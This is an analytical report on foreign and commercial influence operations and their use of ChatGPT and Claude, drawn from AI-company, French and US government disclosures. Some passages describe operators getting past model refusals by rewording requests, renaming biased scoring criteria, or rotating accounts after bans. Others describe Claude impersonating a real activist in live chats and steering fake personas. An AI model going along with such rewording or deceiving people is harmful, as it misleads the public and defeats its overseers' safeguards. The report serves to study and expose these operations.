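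OpenAI found almost 100 of the operation's articles on about a dozen sites, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets had nearly two million followers on Facebook, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI thought the work resembled a commercial firm's but named no client.

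OpenAI rated Bogus Bylines a Four because news sites had carried its articles. It had earlier given No Bell and Trolling Stone low Fours for the same reason. An operation can earn a high rating by persuading a few editors, even if hardly any readers respond. Small publications often need free commentary, and a fluent article with a polite pitch may be enough to persuade their editors. The run of Fours in 2026 may mean that operators are approaching editors more often, but it is weak evidence that their influence on the public has grown.

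### Did Iran copy the Russian method?

The earliest known Bogus Bylines article appeared seven months before OpenAI published its report on No Bell and more than a year before it exposed the Burke Institute, so the Iranian operators can't have got the idea from those reports. They could still have read about older Russian cases, such as PeaceData, or noticed Russian articles in the outlets they were approaching.

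The operations also used different methods. Dark Clark hired researchers, and the Burke Institute copied scholars' work to fill a website. The Iranian operators needed only names, biographies and articles that an editor would accept. No Bell most resembles the Iranian operation because it also placed articles under a false name, but nobody has published evidence that the two shared text or accounts, or that payments passed between them.

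False experts are so common among unconnected operators that finding them in both an Iranian and a Russian operation is little evidence that one copied the other. The cases in Anthropic's September report include a French advertising agency and a Turkish technology company that both invented reporters, and an operation linked to the United Arab Emirates that copied a real Swiss organisation's identity. One of the Iranian propaganda bodies attributed false claims to the American think tanks CSIS, Brookings and RAND, much as the Burke Institute borrowed Fukuyama's name. OpenAI said that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

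Two Russian operations are more likely to be connected. Johnson reports that the Dark Clark operators asked ChatGPT far more about Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence network, than about any other Russian organisation. Anthropic separately linked a Claude user in the Central African Republic to Politology. Both operations used a chatbot to help manage local staff, including deciding whom to dismiss. If both belong to Politology, one organisation has used two companies' models for the same task, and the technique hasn't spread to a new operator. The evidence linking Dark Clark to Politology is weaker, because an outsider or a rival might also ask many questions about it.

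### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's report covers governments, companies, party supporters and an exiled opposition group.

| Who used Claude | Main audience | Main use | Breakout category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Russian-speaking media coordinator linked to Politology | Central African Republic | Radio content, staff contracts, forged official documents | 4 |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global viewers | Articles, translations, broadcast captions | None given |
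| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies | Iranians and foreign audiences | Campaign plans, manuals, personas | 3 |
| An operator linked to UAE officials | The UN, European politicians, people following Sudan's war | Testimony, dossiers, sham human-rights reports | 3 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Six continents | Rewritten news for about 70 sham sites | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Malaysia | Software for fake accounts and voter targeting | 2 |
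| People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonation, profiling, AI-generated spokespeople | 2 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power | Invented news for livestreams | 3 |
| One marketer in Kenya | Kenyans | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |

Several of these operators used Claude for office work. The coordinator in the Central African Republic worked with Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded by the Wagner Group. Claude wrote contracts requiring employees to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, along with criteria for scoring their articles. The operators did the scoring themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the criteria, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

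The Iranian users had Claude write doctrine manuals, plans for amplifying posts, and a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence projects for an organisation under the culture ministry. Another group, based at a seminary in Mashhad, ran a content factory called Manjanegh ("Catapult"), where dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public bulletins under personas with no visible link to the state. Anthropic thought this material would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. That is a reasonable guess for the documents, but nobody measured how long the same people took without Claude or checked whether anyone used the manuals.

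Both companies sold content or engagement in bulk. LKM's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and often gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, several of them posted nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The Turkish company's platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and let users set how many artificial views each politician's posts should get. One request was for a million views for Malaysia's prime minister. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for another official, but Anthropic couldn't verify the seller's figures.

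The platform also ran a sham outlet, *Malaysia Pulse*, which republished articles from CGTN, Xinhua and Sputnik without crediting them. Falsos Amigos had similarly disguised CGTN's work, but Anthropic reported no link between the platform and China. A company that needed free articles had an obvious reason to take them from state media and hide the source.

The most unusual use of AI was in the MEK case, where users had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts through a clone of his account. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know about the impersonation. This is close to the one-to-one persuasion that Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023, although it relied on stealing a trusted person's identity as well as the model's ability to converse. The network also analysed almost 52,000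 messages to build psychological profiles of people inside Iran.

The operator in Bangladesh shows how much one person can now produce. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to have Claude generate headlines, false stories and image prompts in fixed batches, producing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience, so the remark is better evidence of what the operator intended than of what viewers believed.

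Anthropic's summary states some findings more firmly than its case studies do, and the more cautious version is safer to rely on. For example, the summary lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The case study on the UAE-linked operation says only that the operator wanted two people to deliver the testimony, and that Anthropic could not confirm it had reached its intended audience.

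Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The content that reached the most people came from state broadcasters and other established outlets. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that appeared on Sputnik's Telegram channel and the website of the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. They included false claims about Maia Sandu before the 2025 election, when Operation Undercut, Overload and CopyCop were also attacking her. These outlets already had audiences, and AI only helped their staff produce more.

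### Manuals, shared files and a course

The AI companies' records include material that operators wrote to teach a method to others, which outside investigators almost never find. One user in Anthropic's influence cases was building a course on the workflow. In the MEK operation, a user loaded the group's founding doctrine into an AI agent's long-term memory so that colleagues could reuse it. The agent's files also held approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. People in separate workspaces followed the same playbook, and they would not have needed to speak to each other because the shared setup already contained the instructions.

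Similarly, a local Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents, then wrote up the workflow as a manual, including a prompt that told the model to act as a national security analyst. A prompt like this can pass on almost all of a technique, even to a new user who doesn't understand why it works. An investigator who found the same long prompt in two organisations' accounts would also have much better evidence that a technique had spread than one who found only that both used fake journalists.

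All of these examples involve teaching within one organisation or movement, except perhaps the course, whose intended students Anthropic doesn't identify. None shows one government teaching another.

The same report has a rare documented case of independent adoption. Anthropic found that two Iranian surveillance units, which shared no code or staff, had separately turned to Claude to fix the same faults in a central case-management system. If two units of one government can arrive at the same solution independently, operators in different countries can too when they have similar problems and the same chatbots.

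### Greater volume without a breakthrough

Google reported in February 2026 that it had seen no breakthrough in what hostile actors could do with AI, but in May it described them using it on an industrial scale. These findings can both be true, because output can rise sharply without any new abilities. LKM's thousands of articles and the Bangladeshi operator's automated batches are large-scale production, but rewriting news and inventing scandals are old methods.

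In October 2025, Microsoft said it had identified more than 200 cases in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, more than double the number in July 2024. Like the totals in takedown reports, this count could have risen because Microsoft was searching harder, though AI tools also became cheaper and better over the same period.

### What operators do after a refusal or a ban

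Refusals often led operators to change their wording. One user asked Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, aiming to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude identified one of the Turkish company's documents as political defamation, the user negotiated milder language and kept building the same system. Anthropic could follow these attempts because the users kept using Claude. After ChatGPT refused the plan against Takaichi, the campaign went ahead anyway, and OpenAI learned this only because the user returned to have a report edited.

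Banned operators sometimes return. OpenAI first removed accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, in August 2024, and in June 2025 listed it under "recidivist influence activity". The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so losing one would have disrupted its work very little.

Companies can recognise operators who return with the same habits. Those who change their methods, or move to a model that nobody monitors, will look new or go undetected, so the number of known returns is a minimum. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after OpenAI passed on a tip about a banned user returning to ChatGPT. The marketer used the same template to promote retail brands and to praise a government minister. OpenAI also described a group of Chinese-language phishing accounts whose users asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, so some operators plan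 to move to another model before anyone bans them.

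## What is known of contractors, movements and other non-state operators

One firm can use the same technique for all its clients, so contractors are an obvious explanation when unrelated campaigns look alike. A technique spreads beyond the contractor only if a client learns to use it alone, an employee takes it to a new job, or the contractor sells software or instructions. Investigators have found many contractors reusing techniques, but very few cases in which a technique reached anyone else.

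Companies were selling disinformation services before ChatGPT was released. Deccan Herald's *Disinformation for hire, a shadow industry, is quietly booming* cites an Oxford University study that identified 65 such companies. They worked in at least 48 countries in 2020, nearly twice as many as the year before. Team Jorge, a firm that journalists exposed in 2023, claimed to have interfered in 33 presidential elections and won 27 of them. EUvsDisinfo lists political parties, corporations and, allegedly, state-linked actors among its clients. The firm had good reason to exaggerate its record, but the range of clients is plausible. Gouliev's *Disinformation-as-a-Service* also describes networks that sell to both states and private clients, much as criminals sell hacking.

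### One system, several campaigns

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an "influence-as-a-service" operation that used one system for at least four campaigns. The Hacker News (2025) describes 100 personas on Facebook and X that engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Some content praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Other content covered energy security for European audiences and cultural identity for Iranian audiences, supported Albanian figures, or promoted politicians and development projects in Kenya.

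The operators stored each persona as a record in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information. The records tracked the persona's characteristics, its past activity and the themes it was supposed to push. The operators used Claude to decide, in keeping with the persona's politics, when its account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. Claude also wrote the comments in the persona's voice and native language, and wrote prompts for two image generators. If anyone accused an account of being a bot, the operators' instructions were to answer with humour or sarcasm.

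Most operators in the AI companies' reports used a model to write text and decided themselves where to post it. In this case, Claude also made the small decisions that a persona's manager would otherwise make many times a day. The design probably made it easy to take on another client, since the operators could write new persona records without changing the rest of the system.

The technique moved from one client's campaign to another's, but the same operator apparently ran them all. Anthropic did not know who the clients were, and the clients may never have learned how the system worked. The campaigns resembled those of state-affiliated operators, which is a clue to who paid for them but does not indicate who designed the software.

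Anthropic considered it especially novel to have a model decide when accounts should act. Meta and Anthropic have since described other operators who automated their accounts, including the Israeli "Mother-Child" network and the Turkish technology company. Both could have read about the 2025 case, but a programmer who already controls accounts with software and has access to a language model could easily think of connecting the two independently.

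STOIC, a political campaign firm in Tel Aviv, used the same accounts in different campaigns. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) describes articles and comments that the firm aimed at Canada, the United States and Israel, and then at India, while apparently preparing a campaign in Ghana. Some of this content praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, while some attacked Qatari investment in America or India's ruling party. Between 1 and 4 May 2024, one X account posted a comment that seemed meant to establish its persona, then one about Canada and then one about India. Such switches are good evidence that politically unrelated campaigns have the same operator.

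STOIC's work was careless. Several accounts had the same AI-generated face, and sometimes two of them replied to the same post. A comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. CyberScoop reported that Meta removed 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts related to the campaign, which had reached relatively few people. According to The Independent, STOIC advertised a system that could "automatically create targeted content" and distribute it quickly, but almost nobody outside the firm's own network engaged with its content. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said distribution remained the main obstacle for such operations, KQED reported.

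OpenAI acted against STOIC, a private firm, at the same time as two Russian operations, a Chinese one and an Iranian one. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) shows that the five used its models for many of the same jobs, such as writing comments and articles in several languages. These are obvious uses for a chatbot, so the operators may have arrived at them independently. None of the five operations rated higher than Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

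French investigators have linked campaigns in five places to one method, and possibly to one company. Before France's municipal elections in March 2026, a network of websites and fake accounts attacked three candidates from the left-wing party La France Insoumise. Stargardter (2026) reports that the head of the French agency VIGINUM said operations in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York also appeared to have used the method.

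VIGINUM found that four of the French-language sites, which the operators set up between 9 and 19 February, shared an IP address and a page template. Images on three of them had the same author in their metadata. Two of the sites had pictures made with Google's Gemini. On Facebook, 500 pages liked the first post from one of the campaign's pages on the day it appeared, and many of these were supposed beauty pages with no followers. Even so, few people saw the campaign.

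Hebrew characters in one site's data and a TikTok account located in Israel suggested that the operator was there. VIGINUM judged that an Israeli firm called BlackCore was probably behind the campaigns, but it could not establish who had done what because BlackCore had links to a wider group of private Israeli security companies. The published evidence fits two explanations. BlackCore may have run all five campaigns, taking its method from country to country, or several companies may have been involved. In the second case, they probably shared tools or staff, which would mean the technique spread between operators. The known use of AI in the French campaign was modest, and the fake likes didn't require it.

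### What contractors promise their clients

Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to run an influence campaign and to market it. OpenAI calls the operation High Five, partly because it used five TikTok channels to promote President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The operators had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for large numbers of comments on each theme, typically ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. Dozens of TikTok accounts with almost no followers posted these comments under the channels' videos. The operators also used ChatGPT to write statistical analyses and sales pitches about the campaign, probably for the current client and any future ones.

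The company had little success. None of the comments OpenAI found drew more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. The operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news outlets on Facebook, but they posted only several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one ABS-CBN story. Views of the TikTok videos ranged from under 100 to over a million, but OpenAI advised caution about these figures because many of the comments were fake. OpenAI rated the operation Category Two.

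STOIC, High Five and the Chinese operation Sneer Review all wrote comments under their own posts. OpenAI published its findings on STOIC more than eight months before High Five's channels began posting, so High Five, a Philippine company, could have copied the idea. It also had a business reason to come up with the idea independently. A contractor has to show a client some activity, and can guarantee it by supplying both the posts and the replies. With a language model, the replies cost almost nothing to write. Any firm that sells engagement would have this incentive, even if it never looked at other firms' work.

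The Russian operation that OpenAI calls Fish Food belonged to Rybar, a network whose main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI found that a user had asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could provide. These included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual investigative website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The same user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what seemed to be an election interference team in Africa, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. Another prompt outlined a campaign in Madagascar that might include inflaming protests there. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

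OpenAI named no buyer for Rybar's proposals and found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched them. The proposals are good evidence of what Rybar wanted to sell but much weaker evidence of what it could do. Even a completed sale would mostly have given the client a service rather than Rybar's method.

Rybar's user also wrote material for accounts that had no declared connection to the network. In one case, the user generated seven English-language tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI thought the number of followers probably explained the difference.

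That explanation is convincing but incomplete. The larger account had about 730 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. It received roughly one view for every four followers, compared with one for every fifteen at the smaller account. X's recommendations, the wording of the tweets or the time of posting could explain the rest of the gap. OpenAI counted the followers on 26 January 2026, so the numbers may have been different when the tweets appeared. The comparison shows that AI-written text can reach a large audience if a popular account posts it. It can't show whether a person would have written a more successful tweet, because the model wrote all seven.

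OpenAI could not determine how the text got from ChatGPT to these accounts. Rybar may have run the accounts itself, or it may have sent the comments to their owners to post. If so, the owners would have received finished text without necessarily learning how to produce it. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category Three because its content spread widely on social media but no mainstream outlet seemed to have picked it up.

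### Written instructions

Trolling Stone offers better evidence that one group taught another. The operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. OpenAI traced parts of it to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and thought other parts probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, who was connected to a for-hire operator, wrote prompts in English, while the others mostly wrote in Russian. But they worked on the same Facebook Pages, which posed as Argentine news outlets and were registered on 14 and 15 October 2025.

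Some users had ChatGPT write short general news stories for the Pages or translate articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. Others generated comments on those articles, which a range of accounts then posted. The operation's accounts also complained about a *Rolling Stone Argentina* article that had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". They left these comments under the magazine's posts about music, where one reader replied "eh????". Some of the comments cited a rebuttal that a Russian-speaking member of the operation had edited with ChatGPT the day before it was published.

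A user in Pakistan once asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that someone had sent them. The instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the user to report progress daily. A Russian-speaking user asked ChatGPT to translate a second set of instructions into English, apparently for the first user's colleague. These covered the expected number of posts and how to make the fake accounts look convincing.

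These documents show people passing on a method for running personas, which most similarities between operations cannot show. But those people were working on the same campaign. The for-hire operator probably already knew how to run fake accounts, and nobody has shown that it used the instructions for a later client. OpenAI describes the instructions as covering posting and appearances, so they are weak evidence that anyone taught anyone else to use AI. They do suggest that techniques can pass from a client to a contractor, and then to the contractor's other clients.

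The company behind the data-centre comments, a campaign OpenAI calls Data Center Bandwagon, also put its method in writing. One report that OpenAI saw the operators edit, about Facebook, recommended building personas with believable daily lives, having new accounts start with lifestyle, current-affairs or professional content, and having the accounts interact so that their messages looked popular. It also proposed paid advertising and testing different topics, formats and audiences. There is no public evidence that the company gave the document to new employees or adapted it for different clients, though a company could do either.

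Its staff also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and had ChatGPT write messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America, to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI thought this use of invented immigrants to encourage an influencer was new. A second operation using the same tactic would be better evidence of a connection than another batch of AI-written comments, but it would not be conclusive, because others could copy the idea now that OpenAI has published it.

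### Movements and extremist groups

The people behind Trolling Stone may have belonged to a movement, but OpenAI did not say who paid for the work. Some of the operation's Russian-speaking users also wrote advertisements for women's groups that mentioned yoga, meditation and shamanism. Press reports have described such activities as a way to recruit people into Rudnev's alleged cult, but OpenAI could not confirm what these groups were. If a movement did pay for the work, it hired an operator to do at least part of it. The MEK users in Anthropic's report did their own work. Neither case shows a method passing from one movement to another.

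Extremist groups have also used synthetic presenters. After gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, Islamic State supporters circulated a news bulletin about the attack with an AI-generated newsreader. They did not need to learn this from Spamouflage, a Chinese operation that had promoted similar videos more than a year earlier. Television had made the format familiar to everyone, and the Islamic State had its own news agency and published propaganda in many languages long before these tools existed. The bulletin was open propaganda, since the supporters did not hide their allegiance.

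Investigators also have to check that an extremist group is real. The operators of the French campaign revived the name of Forsane Alizza, a radical Islamist group active in France from 2010 to 2012, and used it to praise a sham political project for Muslim voters. The project's website listed candidates from La France Insoumise. The operators also invented a Catholic nationalist association that warned the public about the project. VIGINUM thought the quarrel was probably meant to draw attention to both sides. Anyone who believed the accounts were genuine could have reported that Islamists and nationalists were adopting the same online methods, when one operator had probably created both sets of accounts.

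### Political content made for money

Some people publish political content only to make money. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, VIGINUM's deputy head, told Pédech (2026) in an interview for *Ingérences numériques étrangères* that this activity was clearly accelerating. She described foreign opportunists who sensationalise content to attract engagement and earn money from automated advertising, platforms' payments to creators and the later sale of the accounts.

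Like the accounts that posted AI-generated videos of the Iran war for money, these opportunists have good reason to imitate whatever is popular. But they mostly copy the subject and format of a post, so a sudden wave of similar videos is poor evidence that anyone has learned a new technique from someone else.

Account resale connects this business to political operators, because a seller can build an audience with whatever is popular and then sell the account to a political buyer. STOIC acquired new accounts after platforms disabled its old ones. CyberScoop found that one Instagram account in STOIC's network, United Citizens of Canada, dated from 2019 and had changed its username at least five times, while many of the network's other accounts and websites were a few months old. The Instagram account may have had previous owners, although an operator can also rename its own account.

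Profit-seekers also make influence operations harder to count. Dhiver said that their activity often meets all the French criteria for foreign digital interference, even though its operators have no political aim. A definition that requires an attempt to sway opinion would exclude the same accounts. VIGINUM's findings on the 2026 elections include another network, Hydras Danbau, which used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 French-language websites to spread divisive content about current affairs. Dhiver did not say whether its owners wanted money or influence. Investigators can see what such pages publish, but they usually need payment records to tell which motive is behind them.

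### Private firms and government clients

A government can pay a private firm for one campaign without being involved in its others. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC $2 million to influence American lawmakers and public opinion. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied it. Even if the payment was real, it would not show that the ministry wanted STOIC's comments against India's ruling party. An investigator who attributed all of the firm's work to Israel could report a government campaign that never existed. BlackCore's sponsorship is even less certain, because VIGINUM could not identify a sponsor and Israel's embassy in Paris denied any intention to interfere in French politics.

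In the data-centre case, a private Chinese company probably employed the staff and its provincial government clients presumably set the goals, so neither "state" nor "private" fully describes the operation. China has had such firms for some time. GoLaxy was marketing a system for monitoring public opinion to government and corporate clients as early as 2009, according to Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026). In Russia, the Social Design Agency is also a company, although its best-known campaigns serve the state.

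Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, now controls Politology, the successor to Prigozhin's influence network. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices, from April and May 2026, for basic ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions costing a little over €20 a month each. The investigators traced the invoices to Artur Tevosyan, whom they identify as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. One invoice was in the name of a former French embassy employee whom Politology-affiliated media outlets had attacked.

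OpenAI connected the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it suspended. Their users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the country and done open-source research. Many journalists and diplomats make similar requests, so there was little reason for a model to refuse them. Anthropic's later case of a media coordinator linked to Politology in the same country may involve the same person, but only the dates and the job description publicly connect the two cases.

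The invoices show only that somebody bought two ordinary subscriptions, although the investigation's title suggests that the SVR supplied the tools. Tevosyan ran a translation business in Paris from 2023 to the end of 2025, when many translators were starting to use chatbots. He could have bought the subscriptions on instructions from Moscow, or he could have picked up the habit as a translator, in which case a state-controlled organisation would have acquired the technique through an employee's previous work.

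Staff can move between rival governments. Around 2008 US Special Operations Command launched a programme of foreign-language news websites, and Congress nominally ended its funding in 2014. According to Lawfare, the Russian state outlet Sputnik then hired at least one of the contractors who ran the sites. The contractor would have known how to produce news for foreign readers on a government's behalf, but Sputnik could have found that skill in many places. Some of the early American sites also openly named the military as their sponsor, so not all of the work was covert.

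## Government disclosures, court filings and leaked documents

Two invoices connected Politology to its chatbot subscriptions, but investigators seldom get such records. Most become public through governments, courts and leaks. Governments can seize servers, intercept messages and demand bank records. Leaked files can contain budgets, orders and internal quarrels. Platform companies see none of this activity because it happens outside the accounts on their services.

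Each kind of document has its own weakness. Governments choose what to publish and rarely explain how they know it. To get a search warrant, prosecutors only need to persuade a judge that a crime is probable, with no defence lawyer present. Suspects in Russia are unlikely ever to contest the claims at trial. Contractors write sales pitches and work reports to impress clients. Whoever leaks files may have withheld others.

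### Meliorator

In July 2024 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands exposed Meliorator, a program for running networks of fake personas on X. According to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, a deputy editor-in-chief of the Russian state broadcaster RT led its development. The developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The department seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts. One account, posing as a Minneapolis resident, posted a video in which President Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces.

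The FBI's technical advisory, *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), describes how the program worked. Users called an invented identity a "soul" and an automated action a "thought". They picked a type of persona, and the program filled in the location, politics and biography. Accounts with full profiles did most of the posting, while nearly empty ones mainly liked what others had shared. A third type, which the developers built from data collected elsewhere, looked the most genuine and amplified false stories. As of June 2024 the program worked only on X, but its code also contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

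The FBI's director presented the case as the first disruption of a Russian bot farm enhanced by generative AI, but the AI involved seems fairly modest. The program, Meliorator, relied for portraits and biographical details on Faker, a free tool that programmers commonly use to fill test databases with made-up people. The advisory states that Meliorator could fit a message to a persona, but it does not state whether a language model wrote the messages.

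Meliorator passed from one organisation to another. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, set up what the Justice Department calls a private intelligence organisation, with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members had access to the bot farm. They included RT employees, among them the editor who had led Meliorator's development, so the FSB officer had no need to study or buy RT's methods. The developers had planned for RT "or any operator of the bot farm" to use Meliorator, but no public evidence shows that anyone outside these two organisations did.

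Meliorator also resembles later operations. The influence-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 kept its personas in JSON files, as Meliorator did, and the advisory had been public for months by then. The Iranian network on Instagram, like Meliorator, divided its accounts into detailed and simple ones. Neither similarity is good evidence of copying, because JSON is a standard format that most web programmers would choose by default, and dividing accounts like this is an obvious way to save work.

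The evidence is weaker than the number of governments involved suggests. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Russian state-sponsored media organization leverages AI-enhanced “Meliorator” software* draws on the same joint analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation. X had already suspended many of the accounts itself, which supports the claim that they were fake. The evidence for the FSB's involvement comes from the affidavits.

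### The Center for Geopolitical Expertise and its server

On 31 December 2024 the United States sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* describes the centre as working on orders from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The centre used generative AI to produce false stories about the 2024 American election and spread them across sham news sites that appeared to confirm one another.

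The centre built its own server for the AI tools and their output because foreign hosting companies would have blocked the work. The GRU helped pay for the server, at least 100 websites, and part of the rent on the apartment where the server stood. No social media company could have learned about the rent. The server's location in an apartment also suggests that the equipment was small. A state client can pay for a contractor to run models privately when the contractor couldn't otherwise afford to.

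This shift was apparently away from web hosts rather than from an AI company that had refused requests. The Treasury did not name a model, but Recorded Future later found signs that CopyCop, the network tied to John Mark Dougan, used altered Llama 3 models.

The sanctions notice clearly describes the orders and money but not who thought of using AI. A French government report, published by the SGDSN, the secretariat for defence and national security to which VIGINUM belongs, dates Dougan's first sites with AI-rewritten news to before 2024. Western hosts blocked several of his domains in early 2024, and he may have turned to the centre and the GRU for a new server. On that account, the GRU paid to expand a method that its contractor already used. But the report also cites documents, which the *Washington Post* got from a European intelligence service, that date a GRU officer's payments to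 Dougan to April 2022, so the officer could have suggested the method.

The Treasury accused the centre of manipulating a video about a vice-presidential candidate. GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* points out that officials did not say which candidate. The candidate was probably Tim Walz. In an October 2024 video that VIGINUM has attributed to the same Russian operators, a supposed former student falsely accused Walz of assault. The video had more than five million views on X within a day.

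The Treasury also sanctioned an Iranian body in the same announcement, the Cognitive Design Production Center, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guard Corps and had planned operations against the same election. The Treasury did not allege any contact between the Iranian and Russian organisations or accuse the Iranian one of using AI.

### France's report on Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian campaign that spreads invented scandals through staged videos. VIGINUM examined 77 of its operations between August 2023 and 5 March 2025. Thirty-five of them attacked Ukraine, often by claiming that President Zelensky or his family had bought yachts, villas or a car once owned by Hitler.

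The operators often began by posting a video of a supposed whistle-blower on a new or little-used account. They then paid a news site, often in Africa or the Middle East, to publish an article about the video, so that the story seemed to come from that site. CopyCop's sites and pro-Russian influencers spread the story. Since at least February 2024, the operators had used AI-generated voices or faces, which let them show a whistle-blower's face without revealing an actor's. More than half of the operations probably still involved hired amateurs. Many read from scripts, and VIGINUM noticed strong eastern European accents in the French and English videos.

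The SGDSN report has unusually good evidence that operators bought accounts and publicity. Three YouTube accounts that Storm-1516 used for separate stories in September 2023 were all created on 30 September 2022, so the operators probably got them from one supplier. The owner of an X account admitted taking $100 to post a video about illegal Haitian voters. The news site The South African acknowledged that an intermediary paid it about €620 for an article. The recipients of these payments didn't need to learn how anyone made the videos.

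VIGINUM also found one of the clearest signs that staff had carried a method from one organisation to another. Like the Internet Research Agency before it, Storm-1516 hired amateur actors, posted comments under Western news articles and paid African sites. At least 17 of the outlets were the same. VIGINUM thought such exact and repeated borrowing could mean former agency staff had passed on their working practices. The shared outlets are better evidence of this than the shared tactics, since a newcomer could think of paying a newspaper but would be less likely to pick the same 17.

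The two organisations also worked together. On 20 October 2023 someone registered azov-france.fr, which VIGINUM attributes to the agency's network with high confidence. Ten days later Storm-1516 released false testimony from an Algerian man who claimed to have joined Ukraine's Azov battalion, apparently to publicise the site. VIGINUM concluded that this and a similar case in December required the two to coordinate. If they were already cooperating, Storm-1516 could as easily have learned the older methods from people still working for the agency's network as from those who had left.

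VIGINUM connects Storm-1516's appearance with the reorganisation of Prigozhin's media network after his death on 23 August 2023. But VIGINUM's own list dates the first Storm-1516 operation to 20 August, so his death can't have prompted it. Staff may have started moving after his failed mutiny in June.

None of the methods that Storm-1516 seems to have inherited required AI. It apparently added synthetic voices and faces about six months after it started, but the French report doesn't establish where the operators learned to make them. According to VIGINUM, CopyCop's operators learned from investigators' public reports and, from January 2024, stopped making technical mistakes the reports had described, perhaps with help from the centre and the GRU. Their articles, however, still contained stray chatbot replies in 2025.

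American and French officials disagree about how much they can prove. The Treasury stated as fact that a GRU unit worked directly with Korovin's centre. VIGINUM could not confirm that the centre, the GRU's Unit 29155 or the officer accused of paying Dougan took a direct part in Storm-1516. It found leaked personal data that listed the officer's probable address as GRU headquarters, but its English summary still called him only a "potential officer" of the unit. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued the same day as VIGINUM's report, was less cautious and said Russia had created Storm-1516. Washington may hold better intelligence than it has released, but outsiders can check much more of the French case, which lists the sites, accounts and dates.

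### The Social Design Agency and its clients

In September 2024 the Justice Department published an FBI agent's affidavit about Doppelgänger. The agent alleged that Russia's Presidential Administration directed the Social Design Agency and its partner Structura, and cited internal plans and notes of meetings with officials. That same month, European journalists reported on a separate leak of the agency's files. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite ISD research that linked Doppelgänger to a supplier further down the chain, a small Moscow marketing company called Argon Labs.

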